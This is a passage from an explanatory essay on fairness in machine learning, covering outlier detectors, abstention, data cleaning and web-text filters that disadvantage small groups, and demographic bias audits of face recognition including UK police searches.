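If a system could recognise such people, it could pass them to someone able to look at their circumstances. OCAD University's *Trust Meter Technical Specification* (May 2026) recommends this as a way to put the Canadian standard into practice. The Trust Meter is a non-binding guidance document and prescribes no particular technique.

Its central proposal is out-of-distribution detection, an extra step that measures how similar each new case is to the training examples before the model responds. Cases that differ too much go to a human reviewer. Developers should validate the detector on the kind of data it will process in use, because it may not perform as well there as on a standard benchmark. The reviewers need to know enough to judge unusual cases, and their attention is likely to drift if the system is nearly always right. To check for this, the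 specification suggests mixing in artificial cases with known answers. It also says that human decision-makers may be biased against atypical people, so an organisation has to compare the reviewers' decisions with the model's and can't assume that the reviewers' are fairer.

A detector can miss unusual applicants and wrongly flag others. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants are unusual in a way that makes the model unreliable, and a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Reviewers then receive 575 cases, 80 of them unusual, while the other 20 unusual applicants go through the automated route without anyone knowing that the model is unreliable for them. If review takes three weeks, 80% of the unusual applicants wait that long, compared with 5% of everyone else. That would fail the Canadian standard's test of equivalent timeliness, so review has to be fast as well as expert.

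Whether a detector flags Treviranus's friend as an outlier also depends on how it measures similarity. A detector that compares appearances would probably not flag her after training on thousands of wheelchair users. She is unusual because she travels backwards, and a detector can't flag that unless it compares the direction she faces with the direction she moves.

Many systems use a simpler method and hand over a case whenever the model's confidence is low. When Ahmed and colleagues tried this with their wheelchair photographs, setting aside the least certain 30% raised the best model's accuracy on the rest from 92% to 98%. But that is an overall figure, and the 58 photographs set aside could have included all 47 powered chairs. Confidence is an even worse guide in the 2015 story, where the problem was the models' high confidence. A system using this method would not hand over a case if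 its model's confidence was 99.9%.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, measured how letting a model abstain affects groups on which it already performs poorly. They used five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text in which a misleading cue usually accompanies the right answer. In the X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around the lungs often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube. It then misses patients with fluid but no tube, whom doctors may not have diagnosed yet.

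Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more, but the group with the lowest accuracy did much less well. On a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the second-worst, widening the gap between them from 12 points to 20. On three other datasets, the worst group's accuracy rose at some levels of abstention and fell at others. On a dataset of celebrity photographs it fell, because the model's most confident predictions for that group were the most likely to be wrong.

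Dropping a model's least confident predictions can reduce its accuracy. Suppose a model makes predictions about 100 people and gets 60 right. If only 20 of its 50 most confident predictions are right, abstaining on the other 50 reduces its accuracy from 60% to 40%.

The researchers chose datasets with known misleading cues, so their results don't mean that abstention always widens gaps. When they used models trained to reduce the error of the worst-performing group, accuracy was similar across groups before any abstention, and abstention then improved it for each group. Jones and colleagues caution that this training requires a record of which group each example belongs to.

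Later work repeats the warning and proposes fixes. *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency* (2021), by Joshua Lee and colleagues, proved that abstention improves accuracy for every group if a given score means the same chance of a true outcome in each, and proposed a training method that moves models towards this condition. *Classification with Abstention but Without Disparities* (2021), by Nicolas Schreuder and Evgenii Chzhen, gave a method for controlling how often the system abstains on each group. Both methods require the designer to know people's groups, at least while building the system. That may be feasible for men and women, but for disabled people it runs into the same problems of disclosure and variety that led to the search for another remedy. Further guidance from OCAD University recommends reporting the worst accuracy for any subgroup alongside the average, which is useful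 but has the same limitation.

There is also no time to ask anyone at an intersection, so the practical way for a moving car to abstain is to slow down or stop. It should do this when its prediction of where a person is going is uncertain, regardless of how, or whether, its software has classified that person.

### Giving the edges more weight, or asking the person

Treviranus has proposed changing the data instead. Her "lawnmower of justice", which she describes as a very early model, cuts off the top of the bell curve. People then no longer gain from resembling everyone else, and the learning model has to take the edges into account. She reports that systems that give weight to the edges adapt better to change and handle the unexpected better, but she gives no measurements in the talk.

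Of 10,000 people on a normal curve, about 6,827 lie within one standard deviation of the mean, 2,718 between one and two, and 455 further out. Mowing each of the first two bands down to 455 people raises the outer band's share from under 5% to a third, and increases its influence on training, but discards 86% of the records. If the model estimates a rate near 50% for the central band, the margin of error there grows from about 1 percentage point to nearly 5, which the people in the middle may well be able to tolerate.

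But the outer band still contains the same 455 people, so the data hold no more information about them than before. Giving those people larger weights would have a similar effect on training without discarding any records. Neither method helps someone whose type is missing from the data, such as a wheelchair user who travels backwards when nobody in the data does.

Duell-Piening also cites the researcher Wald's suggestion to personalise systems instead of sorting people into classes. *Passable for Whom?* is a recent attempt at this. The study collected 8,883 judgements of pavement scenes from 135 people who use mobility aids, which took them about 56 hours in total. Its system describes a place using public audits and an image model. It then has a short exchange with the user to learn which barriers matter to that person, because the label "wheelchair user" can't show this. This suits a navigation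 app, which deals with the same person repeatedly and can ask questions, but a car approaching a stranger at a crossing has only a few seconds of data on her movement.

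## Outlier detectors and data filters that single out small groups

In OCAD University's Trust Meter guidance, outlier detection helps unusual people by sending their cases to a human reviewer. Banks and police forces use the same technique to choose whom to investigate, and developers use it to clean training data. Both uses can disadvantage small groups, because investigators may look at their members more often without good reason, and a model may never learn from records like theirs.

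### Why detectors flag small groups more often

Fraud is rare and few cases are labelled, so investigators often look for unusual records in the hope that these are riskier. Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2021), in *FAIROD*, point out that members of a minority are also rare, so a detector that looks for rarity will tend to flag them whether or not they commit more fraud. They simulated two groups of equal size, then increased the size of the first relative to the second. As the size ratio grew, the smaller group's outlier scores rose, and the detector flagged its members increasingly often compared with members of the larger group.

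For their main experiments they used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. A record's outlier score is the error in the rebuilt version $G(x)$:

$$s(x) = \lVert x - G(x) \rVert^2.$$

Training minimises the network's total reconstruction error, so a group's influence depends on its share of the data, as in a predictive model. The network therefore learns to rebuild the larger group's patterns better than the smaller group's. The data had no column recording the group, but other columns that differ between the groups are enough to produce the effect.

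In one simulated dataset, the larger group made up about four fifths of the records, and about 5% of each group were true outliers. One feature identified the outliers, and another differed between the groups but was unrelated to whether a record was an outlier. An outlier detector flagged 2.6% of the larger group and 12.8% of the smaller one. Even if it caught every true outlier in the smaller group, about 60% of its flags there were wrong.

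The researchers also tested the detector on 3,982 real tweets. They used a language model to sort the tweets by dialect and sampled them so that 5% in each dialect were abusive. The detector flagged 3.7% of the tweets in mainstream English and 10.2% of those in African American English. Tweets in African American English made up a fifth of the sample but received about 41% of the flags. Since only 5% of these tweets were abusive, at least half of the flags they received were wrong.

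Deepak P and Abraham (2020), in *Fair Outlier Detection*, attribute more of the problem to how a detector measures distance. They studied the local outlier factor, a density method. If a dataset is 75% men and 25% women, and the recorded features make people of the same sex look more alike, a man and a woman can get different scores even when they are equally unusual by any sensible human judgement. The woman has fewer women near her than the man has men, so more of her nearest neighbours are of the opposite sex and further away. Her surroundings therefore look emptier, and she gets the higher outlier score.

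Detectors can also flag too few people in a small group. If designers tune the distance measure so that men and women mix well, they may push a much smaller group, such as transgender people, into a tight cluster. Everyone in that cluster then has close neighbours, so the detector misses those who really are unusual.

Ding, Xi and Akoglu later tested several explanations together in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (2024). They planted known faults in data, including too few records from one group and noisier measurements for one group. All the detection algorithms they studied became unfair under some of these faults, but which faults caused this differed between algorithms. They add that the same patterns can occur naturally, because one group may be more varied than another or consist of several clusters. In that case, correcting every error in the data would not remove the problem, and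 a different algorithm might help more.

### Equalising the flag rates

The correction that Shekhar and colleagues propose, FairOD, adds two penalties to the autoencoder's training:

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{rebuild}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{parity}} + \gamma\, L_{\text{ranking}}.$$

The parity penalty is the size of the correlation between outlier scores and group membership, so reducing it moves the detector towards statistical parity. But a detector could achieve parity perfectly by flagging 5% of each group at random. The ranking penalty discourages this by growing when the new detector departs from the original detector's ordering within each group, especially near the top of the list. The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set how much each part counts. The detector needs everyone's group membership during training but not afterwards.

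| Data (larger group / smaller group) | Flagged by the ordinary detector | Flagged by FairOD |
|---|---|---|
| First simulation | 2.6% / 12.8% | 5.0% / 5.0% |
| Second simulation | 3.6% / 8.1% | 5.0% / 5.0% |
| US census records (men / women) | 3.6% / 4.3% | 5.0% / 5.1% |
| Taiwanese credit-card customers (over 25 / 25 and under) | 4.5% / 6.4% | 4.7% / 6.6% |
| Tweets (mainstream / African American English) | 3.7% / 10.2% | 4.9% / 5.3% |

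The researchers conclude that FairOD achieves parity consistently across datasets, but their credit-card figures don't support this. Younger customers were flagged at 1.44 times the rate of older ones before the correction and 1.41 times afterwards.

Flagging groups at equal rates does little harm to detection. Average precision measures how close the true outliers are to the top of a ranked list, and a random order would score about 5 out of 100 on these data. In the first simulation, it fell from 88 to 82 for the larger group and rose from 58 to 76 for the smaller one, because the detector flagged fewer ordinary members of the smaller group. On the credit-card data, it rose slightly for both groups. On the tweets, FairOD scored 6.2 for each dialect, compared with 6.1 and 5.4 for the ordinary detector. Equal flag rates did little harm there because neither version could find abusive tweets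 much better than chance, so a moderator would have little reason to use either.

Deepak P and Abraham's method, FairLOF, instead adjusts the distances. It starts from each person's distance to their $k$-th nearest neighbour, which is large in sparse areas, and shrinks it:

$$\text{corrected distance} = \text{distance} \times (1 - \lambda\, W\, D\, V).$$

Here $V$ is the share of the person's neighbours who belong to other groups, and $D$ is the share of the dataset that belongs to the person's own group. The value of $W$ is larger the more the ordinary method over-flags small groups, and the analyst chooses $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. In tests on real datasets, the method made the results much fairer, sometimes with a small loss in quality.

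Deepak P and Abraham included the factor $D$ to stop very small groups from receiving very large corrections, but it also leaves the smallest groups with hardly any help. Suppose that $\lambda W$ is 0.5. In a dataset with 25% women, a woman whose neighbours are 80% men has her distance shortened by 10%. Someone from a group that makes up 2% of the data, all of whose neighbours belong to other groups, has theirs shortened by only 1%.

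Shekhar and colleagues object that FairLOF also needs to know a person's group when it makes a decision, which the law forbids in some areas, such as employment and housing. The same objection applies to the simplest fix, which is to rank each group separately and flag the top 5% of each list.

### Fairness without a list of true outliers

Equal opportunity would be a better standard than parity for most investigations, because it requires a detector to find the same share of the real frauds in each group. But an organisation can only check this if it has a list of the real frauds, and with such a list it would probably train an ordinary classifier instead of using an outlier detector.

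Researchers have therefore looked for measures of fairness that need no labels. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness-aware Outlier Ensemble*, combined the scores of many detectors and used two such measures. One compares the groups' average outlier scores. The other checks whether people from different groups with similar recorded features get similar scores. This second measure has the same problem that Deepak P and Abraham describe, because if the features differ between groups for reasons unrelated to fraud, two equally honest people will not count as similar.

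To keep detection from getting worse, they also penalised new scores that moved far from the original ones, assuming that the original scores were the best available. FairOD relies on a similar assumption, that the original detector ranks people correctly within each group. So both methods use the original detector to determine who is unusual, even though there is reason to distrust it. They can correct a detector that scores a whole group too high, but if it misjudges which people within the group are suspicious, they preserve the mistake.

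Deepak P and Abraham defend parity even where one group really has more of what the detector is meant to find. They appeal to luck egalitarianism, the view that people should not be worse off because of things they didn't choose. Nobody chooses their ethnicity, they argue, so groups should share the inconvenience of being flagged in proportion to their size, whatever the underlying rates.

The strength of this argument depends on how often the flags are wrong. Suppose that 4% of the 8,000 people in group A and 8% of the 2,000 in group B commit fraud. A perfect detector would flag 320 people in A and 160 in B. Flagging both groups at the same rate, with the same 480 flags, would mean 384 in A and 96 in B, so investigators would pursue 64 innocent people in A and miss 64 frauds in B. Innocent members of B would gain nothing, since a perfect detector flags none of them. The argument is much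 stronger for a detector like the one for tweets, because most of the extra flags fall on people who have done nothing wrong.

A higher flag rate for one group is defensible when the flags are fairly accurate and independent evidence shows that the underlying rate is higher. It is also easier to defend when being flagged brings a benefit, such as an early health check. Records of past investigations are poor evidence of the underlying rate. If the smaller group receives 41% of the flags and flags are right equally often in both groups, its members will make up 41% of the confirmed cases, even if they are a fifth of the population and no more likely to offend than others. A model trained on those cases would learn to treat the group as higher risk. Requiring equal flag rates, known as parity, doesn't fully solve this either. Shekhar and colleagues proved that when a detector is better than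 chance and satisfies parity, there must be at least one group in which the share of flagged people who are true outliers exceeds the group's real outlier rate.

Random checks avoid the problem because the detector does not influence who is checked. About 550 checks in each group would give an 80% chance of finding a statistically clear difference between rates of 4% and 8%. That many checks would be expensive, but a large welfare office or bank could afford them.

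### Cleaning outliers out of tables

Before training a model on a table of records, developers often run software that looks for outliers and either deletes the records that contain them or replaces the unusual values with the column average. Replacement keeps the person in the data but makes them look ordinary. In the earlier example of a small group with an average score of 65, replacement would change the scores of about two thirds of the members to about 51.

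People usually clean data to make models more accurate, but the gain is often small. *CleanML* (Li, Rao and colleagues, 2019) compared models trained or tested with and without cleaning. Replacing outliers made no significant difference in 61% of 560 comparisons, improved performance in 31% and reduced it in 8%. Most of the improvements came from two datasets, one of brain-wave recordings and one of sensor readings, where performance improved in about half the comparisons. On the other two datasets, of credit records and Airbnb listings, it improved in 12% and got worse in 9%. One likely reason is that an extreme sensor reading is often an error, while an extreme income is often correct.

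These figures need some caution because other researchers later found a bug in the CleanML software that sometimes matched results with the wrong cleaning method. Li and colleagues have since corrected the bug.

Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2023), who found the bug, had extended the software to measure fairness. In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, they trained 26,400 models on five datasets about income, credit and heart disease. They found outliers with a three-standard-deviation rule, Tukey's fences and an isolation forest, which flags records that a few random splits of the data can separate from the rest. They replaced the outlying values with the column's mean or most common value.

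In one study, cleaning outliers left fairness unchanged in 72% of 378 comparisons, worsened it in 20% and improved it in 8%. Better accuracy didn't guarantee better fairness. Where accuracy rose, fairness worsened in 23 comparisons and improved in 15, according to the study's table, though the two numbers are swapped in its text.

The effect of cleaning on fairness depended heavily on the measure used. Across all the kinds of cleaning tested, including filling in missing values and correcting labels, equal opportunity worsened in 33% of comparisons and improved in 7.5%. Predictive parity, which requires the model's positive decisions to be right equally often in each group, worsened in 11% and improved in 17%. In lending, a bank cares about predictive parity because it loses money on bad loans, while equal opportunity matters to applicants who would have repaid.

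Which group had more outliers varied by dataset and detection rule, so the damage doesn't seem to come simply from detectors flagging more people in disadvantaged groups. In a longer journal version published in 2024, Guha and colleagues suggest that common detection methods may mostly find the kinds of error that affect the majority and overlook others, but they had no verified clean data to check this against. They also report that cleaning outliers is very likely to reduce accuracy, whereas in the 2023 results it did so in only 22% of comparisons. The bug may explain part of the change, and so may the repair methods and groups they added. In both versions, when outlier cleaning affects fairness, it usually makes it worse.

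The 2023 study covered 40 combinations of dataset, group, type of error and fairness measure. In 38 of them, at least one cleaning method did not worsen fairness, so developers may be able to find such a method by testing.

These studies replaced values and kept the people. Deleting whole records can do much more damage, as a small test by Liu, Zhou and Rekatsinas (2020), in *Picket*, shows. They added errors to 20% of the records in two datasets, had four filters remove the most suspicious 20%, and counted how many of the clean records in each group survived. Their measure is the difference

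$$\Delta = \frac{\text{clean minority records kept}}{\text{clean minority records}} - \frac{\text{clean majority records kept}}{\text{clean majority records}},$$

so a negative value means that the filter wrongly removed more of the minority. Because they had planted the errors themselves, they knew which records were clean, which gets around the missing list of true outliers.

| Filter | Race, census data | Language, marketing data |
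|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | −45 points | −56 points |
| One-class support vector machine | −3 points | −47 points |
| Picket | −5 points | −37 points |
| Robust variational autoencoder | −3 points | −8 points |

Suppose a dataset contains random errors, and 1,200 of its 8,000 clean records belong to a minority. If an isolation forest removes 5% of the majority's clean records and 50% of the minority's, a gap of 45 percentage points, the minority's share of the clean data falls from 15% to under 9%. Feldman and Zhang's image experiments suggest that the removed records are also the ones whose loss harms a model most.

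The robust variational autoencoder, a relative of the network in FairOD, comes closest to finding errors without removing the minority. It detected random errors well. It was much worse at detecting systematic errors, which depend on values in the data, and with these its gap for language doubled to 16 points. Picket, the researchers' own filter, found errors most consistently but had large gaps for some attributes, a problem they left for future work.

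Developers who want both clean and fair data should also consider the order of the cleaning and fairness steps. In the tests in *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models* (2019), removing planted bad records and duplicates raised accuracy, and a separate step raised fairness. On one dataset, the model was less fair when the fairness step ran first than when it ran last, because the later steps changed the data that the fairness step had worked on.

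### Blocklists and quality classifiers for web text

Language models learn from billions of web pages, too many for anyone to check, so developers use automatic filters to choose the pages. A blocklist is the crudest kind. When Google built C4, a collection of web text for training its T5 model, it discarded every page that contained any word from a public list of obscene and offensive words. The rule ignores context, so one listed word removes a medical article as well as a pornographic page.

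A quality classifier works more like an outlier detector. Developers give it examples of text they consider good and examples of ordinary web pages, and it learns to score new pages by their resemblance to the good ones. For GPT-3, OpenAI's good examples included Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. For the open collection FineWeb-Edu (2024), Hugging Face had a language model rate pages for educational value and trained a classifier on the ratings. DataComp-LM (2024), also open, used instruction-following data and popular Reddit explanations as its good examples and kept roughly the highest-scoring 10% of pages.

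Strict thresholds magnify small differences in score. Suppose scores follow a normal curve and pages from a small community score half a standard deviation lower on average, perhaps because of their dialect or subject. A filter that keeps 90% of other pages keeps 78% of the community's. A stricter filter that keeps 10% of other pages keeps 3.7% of the community's, so the community's share of the data falls by almost two thirds.

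Dodge and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined the pages that C4's blocklist had removed. In a sample of 100,000 of these pages, only about 31% fell into largely sexual clusters. Other clusters dealt with medicine, science or the law, including same-sex marriage. Pages that mentioned lesbian or gay people were among the most likely to be removed. The blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6% in White-aligned English.

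The researchers identified dialect with a model developed on tweets, from the same study as the model Shekhar and colleagues used. On web pages, the model may partly respond to slang and swearing, and the blocklist contains some of the same words. Some of the gap could therefore come from the measurement, but the difference between 42% and 6% is probably too large to be explained by this alone.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) rebuilt a quality filter like GPT-3's and applied it to articles from American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. The scores didn't match other ideas of quality, such as whether news was factual or a book had won literary acclaim, so a developer using the filter would lose some school newspapers without getting more reliable text in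 return.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million self-descriptions from websites, extracted details such as the writers' occupations and locations, and ran ten filters over the self-descriptions. Some quality classifiers acted largely as topic filters, favouring certain occupations and interests. Filters meant only to select English missed English pages from some parts of the world, so a writer's variety of English could exclude a page before any filter assessed its quality.

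In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas and colleagues measured how much African American Language appears in 12 open collections of training text. It was underrepresented in all of them relative to the US population and made up as little as 0.007% of documents. Most of the language, toxicity and quality filters they tested were more likely to keep text in White Mainstream English than text in African American Language.

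### Removing abuse without removing people

Developers have good reasons to filter web text, which contains a great deal of spam and abuse. The abuse is often aimed at minorities, so keeping everything would not serve them well either. Deas and colleagues judged that more than a quarter of the texts in African American Language in C4 might be inappropriate for a model to generate and could reinforce harmful stereotypes. Some of these texts imitate or caricature the dialect, so a collection could contain more text in the dialect and still represent its speakers badly.

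In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models to find out which data filters developers use, then tested the main approaches. The filters reduced harmful content, but they also made groups vulnerable to discrimination less visible in the remaining text. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl and colleagues (2021) had found the same trade-off in finished models, where reducing toxicity made the models worse at predicting text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects.

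None of these studies identified a filter that removes abuse while keeping harmless text from every group at the same rate. Most of the filters in *Data Caricatures* favoured mainstream English, and a filter that treats two dialects equally may do so because it catches little abuse in either. The measure from the *Picket* experiment would show whether a particular filter keeps each group's harmless text at the same rate. Reviewers who know the dialect or community would first have to pick out harmless pages from each group, and the developer could then count how many the filter keeps. About 200 such pages per group would usually be enough to detect a difference between wrongly removing 10% of one group's harmless pages and 20% of another's.

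## Face recognition: where more representative data helps

Filters that remove a community's pages leave a model with fewer examples to learn from. The obvious fix is to collect more, and face analysis software is the best-known case where this appears to have worked. Its worst errors probably came from having too few examples of some groups in the training data, and they shrank quickly after researchers measured and published them.

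### Gender Shades and its re-audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. Existing test collections were of little use for this because 80% of the people in one and 86% in another had lighter skin, so a program could fail on most darker-skinned women and still get a good overall score.

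They therefore assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries with many women in parliament and very different typical skin colours. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers divided the scale into a lighter and a darker half. The table gives the share of each group that the programs misclassified in 2017. The last column comes from *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), which repeated the test in August 2018.

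| Company | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women | Darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

In 2017, darker-skinned women made up 21% of the people in the test but more than 60% of each program's errors. This disparity was not visible in the programs' overall accuracy, which ranged from 88% to 94%.

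Poor photographs do not seem to explain the gap. The portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in lighting and pose, so Buolamwini and Gebru separately checked the South African portraits, which were the most consistent and included people of both skin types. The pattern was the same, and every error that Microsoft's program made on these portraits was on a darker-skinned woman. The 2018 results are further evidence, because the new versions did much better on the same portraits.

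It is less certain that better training data produced the improvement. The companies stressed data in their statements, but none disclosed what data it had added or what else it had changed. They may also have tuned their programs to portraits of this kind. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women in 2018. This suggests that public exposure pushed the other companies to act, although nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's programs a year earlier.

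IBM reported a much better result for its new version, an error rate of 3.5% for darker women on a similar test. But it counted only predictions with a confidence score of at least 99%, which left out many of the difficult faces. To collect more varied faces, the company also built a dataset from photographs on Flickr, and the people in them had never agreed to their use for face recognition.

### False matches

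Face recognition software judges whether two photographs show the same person, which is a different task from guessing a person's sex. It computes a similarity score for the two photographs and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. The false match rate is the share of pairs showing two different people that the software declares a match.

In 2019, NIST tested 189 algorithms and found that false match rates were often 10 to 100 times as high for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. It also reported that rates of missed matches differed much less between groups, and that the most accurate algorithms made far fewer errors of either kind.

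NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a continuing evaluation whose results table dates from March 2025, explains why the two kinds of error behave differently. Missed matches depend heavily on photography, for example on whether the camera underexposes dark skin. False matches occur even with excellent portraits, and become more common for a group when the algorithm gives higher similarity scores to pairs of different people from that group. This can happen if the training data included too few people from the group.

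A strict threshold turns a small shift in scores into a large difference in false match rates, as with the filters for web text. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly matches 3 in 100,000 pairs overall. If scores follow a normal curve, a group whose scores average half a standard deviation higher would have about seven times the false match rate of the others.

Recent systems still show large differences between groups. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) reports that, on photographs of real people, one system's false match rate was 2.5 times the median group's rate for Indian faces and 0.3 times the median for white faces. Its rate for women was 2.5 times its rate for men. Rates varied less in seven open systems, where the highest group's rate was about three to four times the lowest.

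### The threshold in British police searches

British police use face recognition after a crime to search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Forces run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the database's software, made by Cognitec, and published the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

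The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. In 3,914 of the searches it left out the volunteer's own photograph, so anybody the software returned was the wrong person. The table shows how often the software returned anyone in these searches at five thresholds. The last column shows how often it found the right person when the volunteer's photograph was included.

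| Threshold | Black women | Black men | Asian people | White women | White men | Right person found, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 97.4% |
| 0.80 | 9.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 38.5% | 6.2% | 18.6% | 3.2% | 1.6% | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 71.6% | 26.8% | 43.7% | 14.9% | 8.4% | 99.8% |

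Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 lets the system find the right person in eight more searches per thousand. It also raises the number of searches per thousand that return a wrong person, from 99 to 716 for Black women and from almost none to 84 for white men.

The press reported that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women. That ratio holds only at a threshold of 0.80, and it is very imprecise because the 0.1% rate for white women represents about one false positive in 800 searches. At 0.70 the ratio is about 5, but the gap is 57 percentage points, compared with 10 at 0.80. The absolute gap better indicates how many people the errors affect.

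Error rates also differ between groups at a strict threshold. At 0.90, the software never returned the wrong person, but it missed the right one in 13% of searches for Black volunteers, 9% for white volunteers and 2% for Asian volunteers. A missed match does little harm to a suspect, though it may matter to a victim, whereas a false match can make someone in the database a suspect.

Choosing the threshold is therefore a policy decision, as Grother, who works on face recognition at NIST, points out in a slide presentation. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches producing a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained about losing leads, and the council reversed the order a month later. Some of the lost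 leads must have been correct, but the figures don't show how many.

The council and the Home Office would not say what threshold the police now use. The Home Office says the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's results, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower. The Home Office also says that a trained user and an investigating officer check every possible match. The laboratory didn't test those checks, so their effect on the gap is unknown.

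The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the new software made no errors for any group across a wide range of thresholds. Outside that range, error rates differed between groups, but the gaps in false matches were far smaller than the old software's. At a threshold where 2.0% of searches returned a wrong person, the rate was 2.4% for Black volunteers and 1.5% for white volunteers. When the old software had an overall rate of 2.7%, its rate was 5.5% for Black volunteers and 0.04% for white volunteers. At very strict thresholds, however, the new software's missed matches were about as uneven as the old software's. When it missed the right person in 10% of all searches, the rate was 15% for Black volunteers, 10% for white volunteers and 5%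 for Asian volunteers.

A perfect score does not rule out errors. Roughly 590 of the searches without a true match used photographs of Black women, and software that makes no errors in 590 independent searches could still have a true error rate of up to 0.5%. The test photographs were also much clearer than most CCTV images, and the real database is about 100 times as large as the test one, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike. The Home Office plans to choose the settings using these tests and other evidence, and to monitor the system in use.

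The laboratory tested finished products, not how the companies had trained them, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from data. The age of the police software may explain part of it. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police were running version 5.5 of a product that had reached version 5.9 with a newer algorithm.

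### How to tell whether more examples will help

Developers can estimate in advance whether more data would close a gap. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the expected error for a group $a$ into three parts:

$$\text{error}_a = N_a + B_a + V_a.$$

The noise $N_a$ is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the recorded features. The bias $B_a$, in the statistical sense, is the extra error from using a type of model that doesn't fit the group's pattern, such as a straight line where the true relationship is curved. The variance $V_a$ is the extra error that depends on which people were in the training data, and it shrinks as the sample grows. For yes-or-no predictions, the full formula also weights the noise and variance terms.

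The gap between two groups is then

$$\big|(N_0 - N_1) + (B_0 - B_1) + (V_0 - V_1)\big|.$$

More examples reduce differences in variance between groups, a more flexible model reduces differences in bias, and only better features reduce differences in noise. Chen and colleagues proved that if noise differs between groups, equalising their expected errors requires either new information or extra bias or variance. In practice, equalising them usually makes predictions worse for some people.

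To find out which part dominates, a developer trains the model on random subsets of increasing size and plots each group's error against the number of examples $n_a$ from that group. The points usually lie close to a curve of the form

$$\text{error}_a(n_a) = \alpha_a\, n_a^{-\beta_a} + \delta_a.$$

The first term shrinks as the number of examples grows. The constant $\delta_a$ is the lower limit, made up of noise and any bias that remains however much data the developer collects.

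Suppose a model is trained on 40,000 examples from group A and 1,600 from group B, and its error is 6% on group A and 10% on group B. Here are two possible histories for group B, both with $\beta = 0.5$.

| Examples from group B | Error if $\alpha = 2$, $\delta = 5\%$ | Error if $\alpha = 0.4$, $\delta = 9\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 13% |
| 400 | 15% | 11% |
| 1,600 (now) | 10% | 10% |
| 6,400 (predicted) | 7.5% | 9.5% |
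| 40,000 (predicted) | 6% | 9.2% |

Today's error is the same in both columns, so a single audit couldn't tell the two cases apart. Collecting as many examples from B as from A would close the gap in the first case, but would remove less than one of the four percentage points in the second. In the second case, the developer should then try a more flexible model and, if the error floor doesn't drop, look for features that predict better for group B. If no such features exist, the rest of the gap will stay unless group A's predictions get worse.

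The floor is hard to estimate from small samples because the first term dominates there. The developer in this example has seen the curve only up to 1,600 examples, so the predictions for 40,000 are fairly rough.

Chen and colleagues applied the method to US census records, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed a different share of high earners among women than among men, and this gap fell by 40% when the training data grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. From the fitted curves, they estimated that the gap would still be about 4 percentage points with unlimited data. The gap in false positive rates was already at its estimated limit of 8 points, so more data of the same kind would probably not reduce it.

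Their second test, predicting deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, shows that a group's size alone is a poor guide to its error rate. Hispanic patients had the lowest error although they made up only 3.4% of the total, compared with 71% for White patients. Among cancer patients, the error ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. A hospital can use these differences to decide where to look for more examples or better features.

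All these curves measure error against the recorded labels. If the labels reflect past discrimination, a model can have equal errors for both groups and still reproduce that discrimination, a problem Chen and colleagues explicitly set aside. Face recognition largely avoids this problem, because whether two photographs show the same person doesn't depend on anyone's opinion or on how society has treated that person. This is a large part of why better data collection can work so well there.

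### Balanced face datasets and the gaps that remain

If unequal group sizes in the training data were the only cause of unequal accuracy, training on equal numbers would give equal accuracy. Researchers have tried this with BUPT-Balancedface, a dataset balanced across African, Asian, white and Indian faces.

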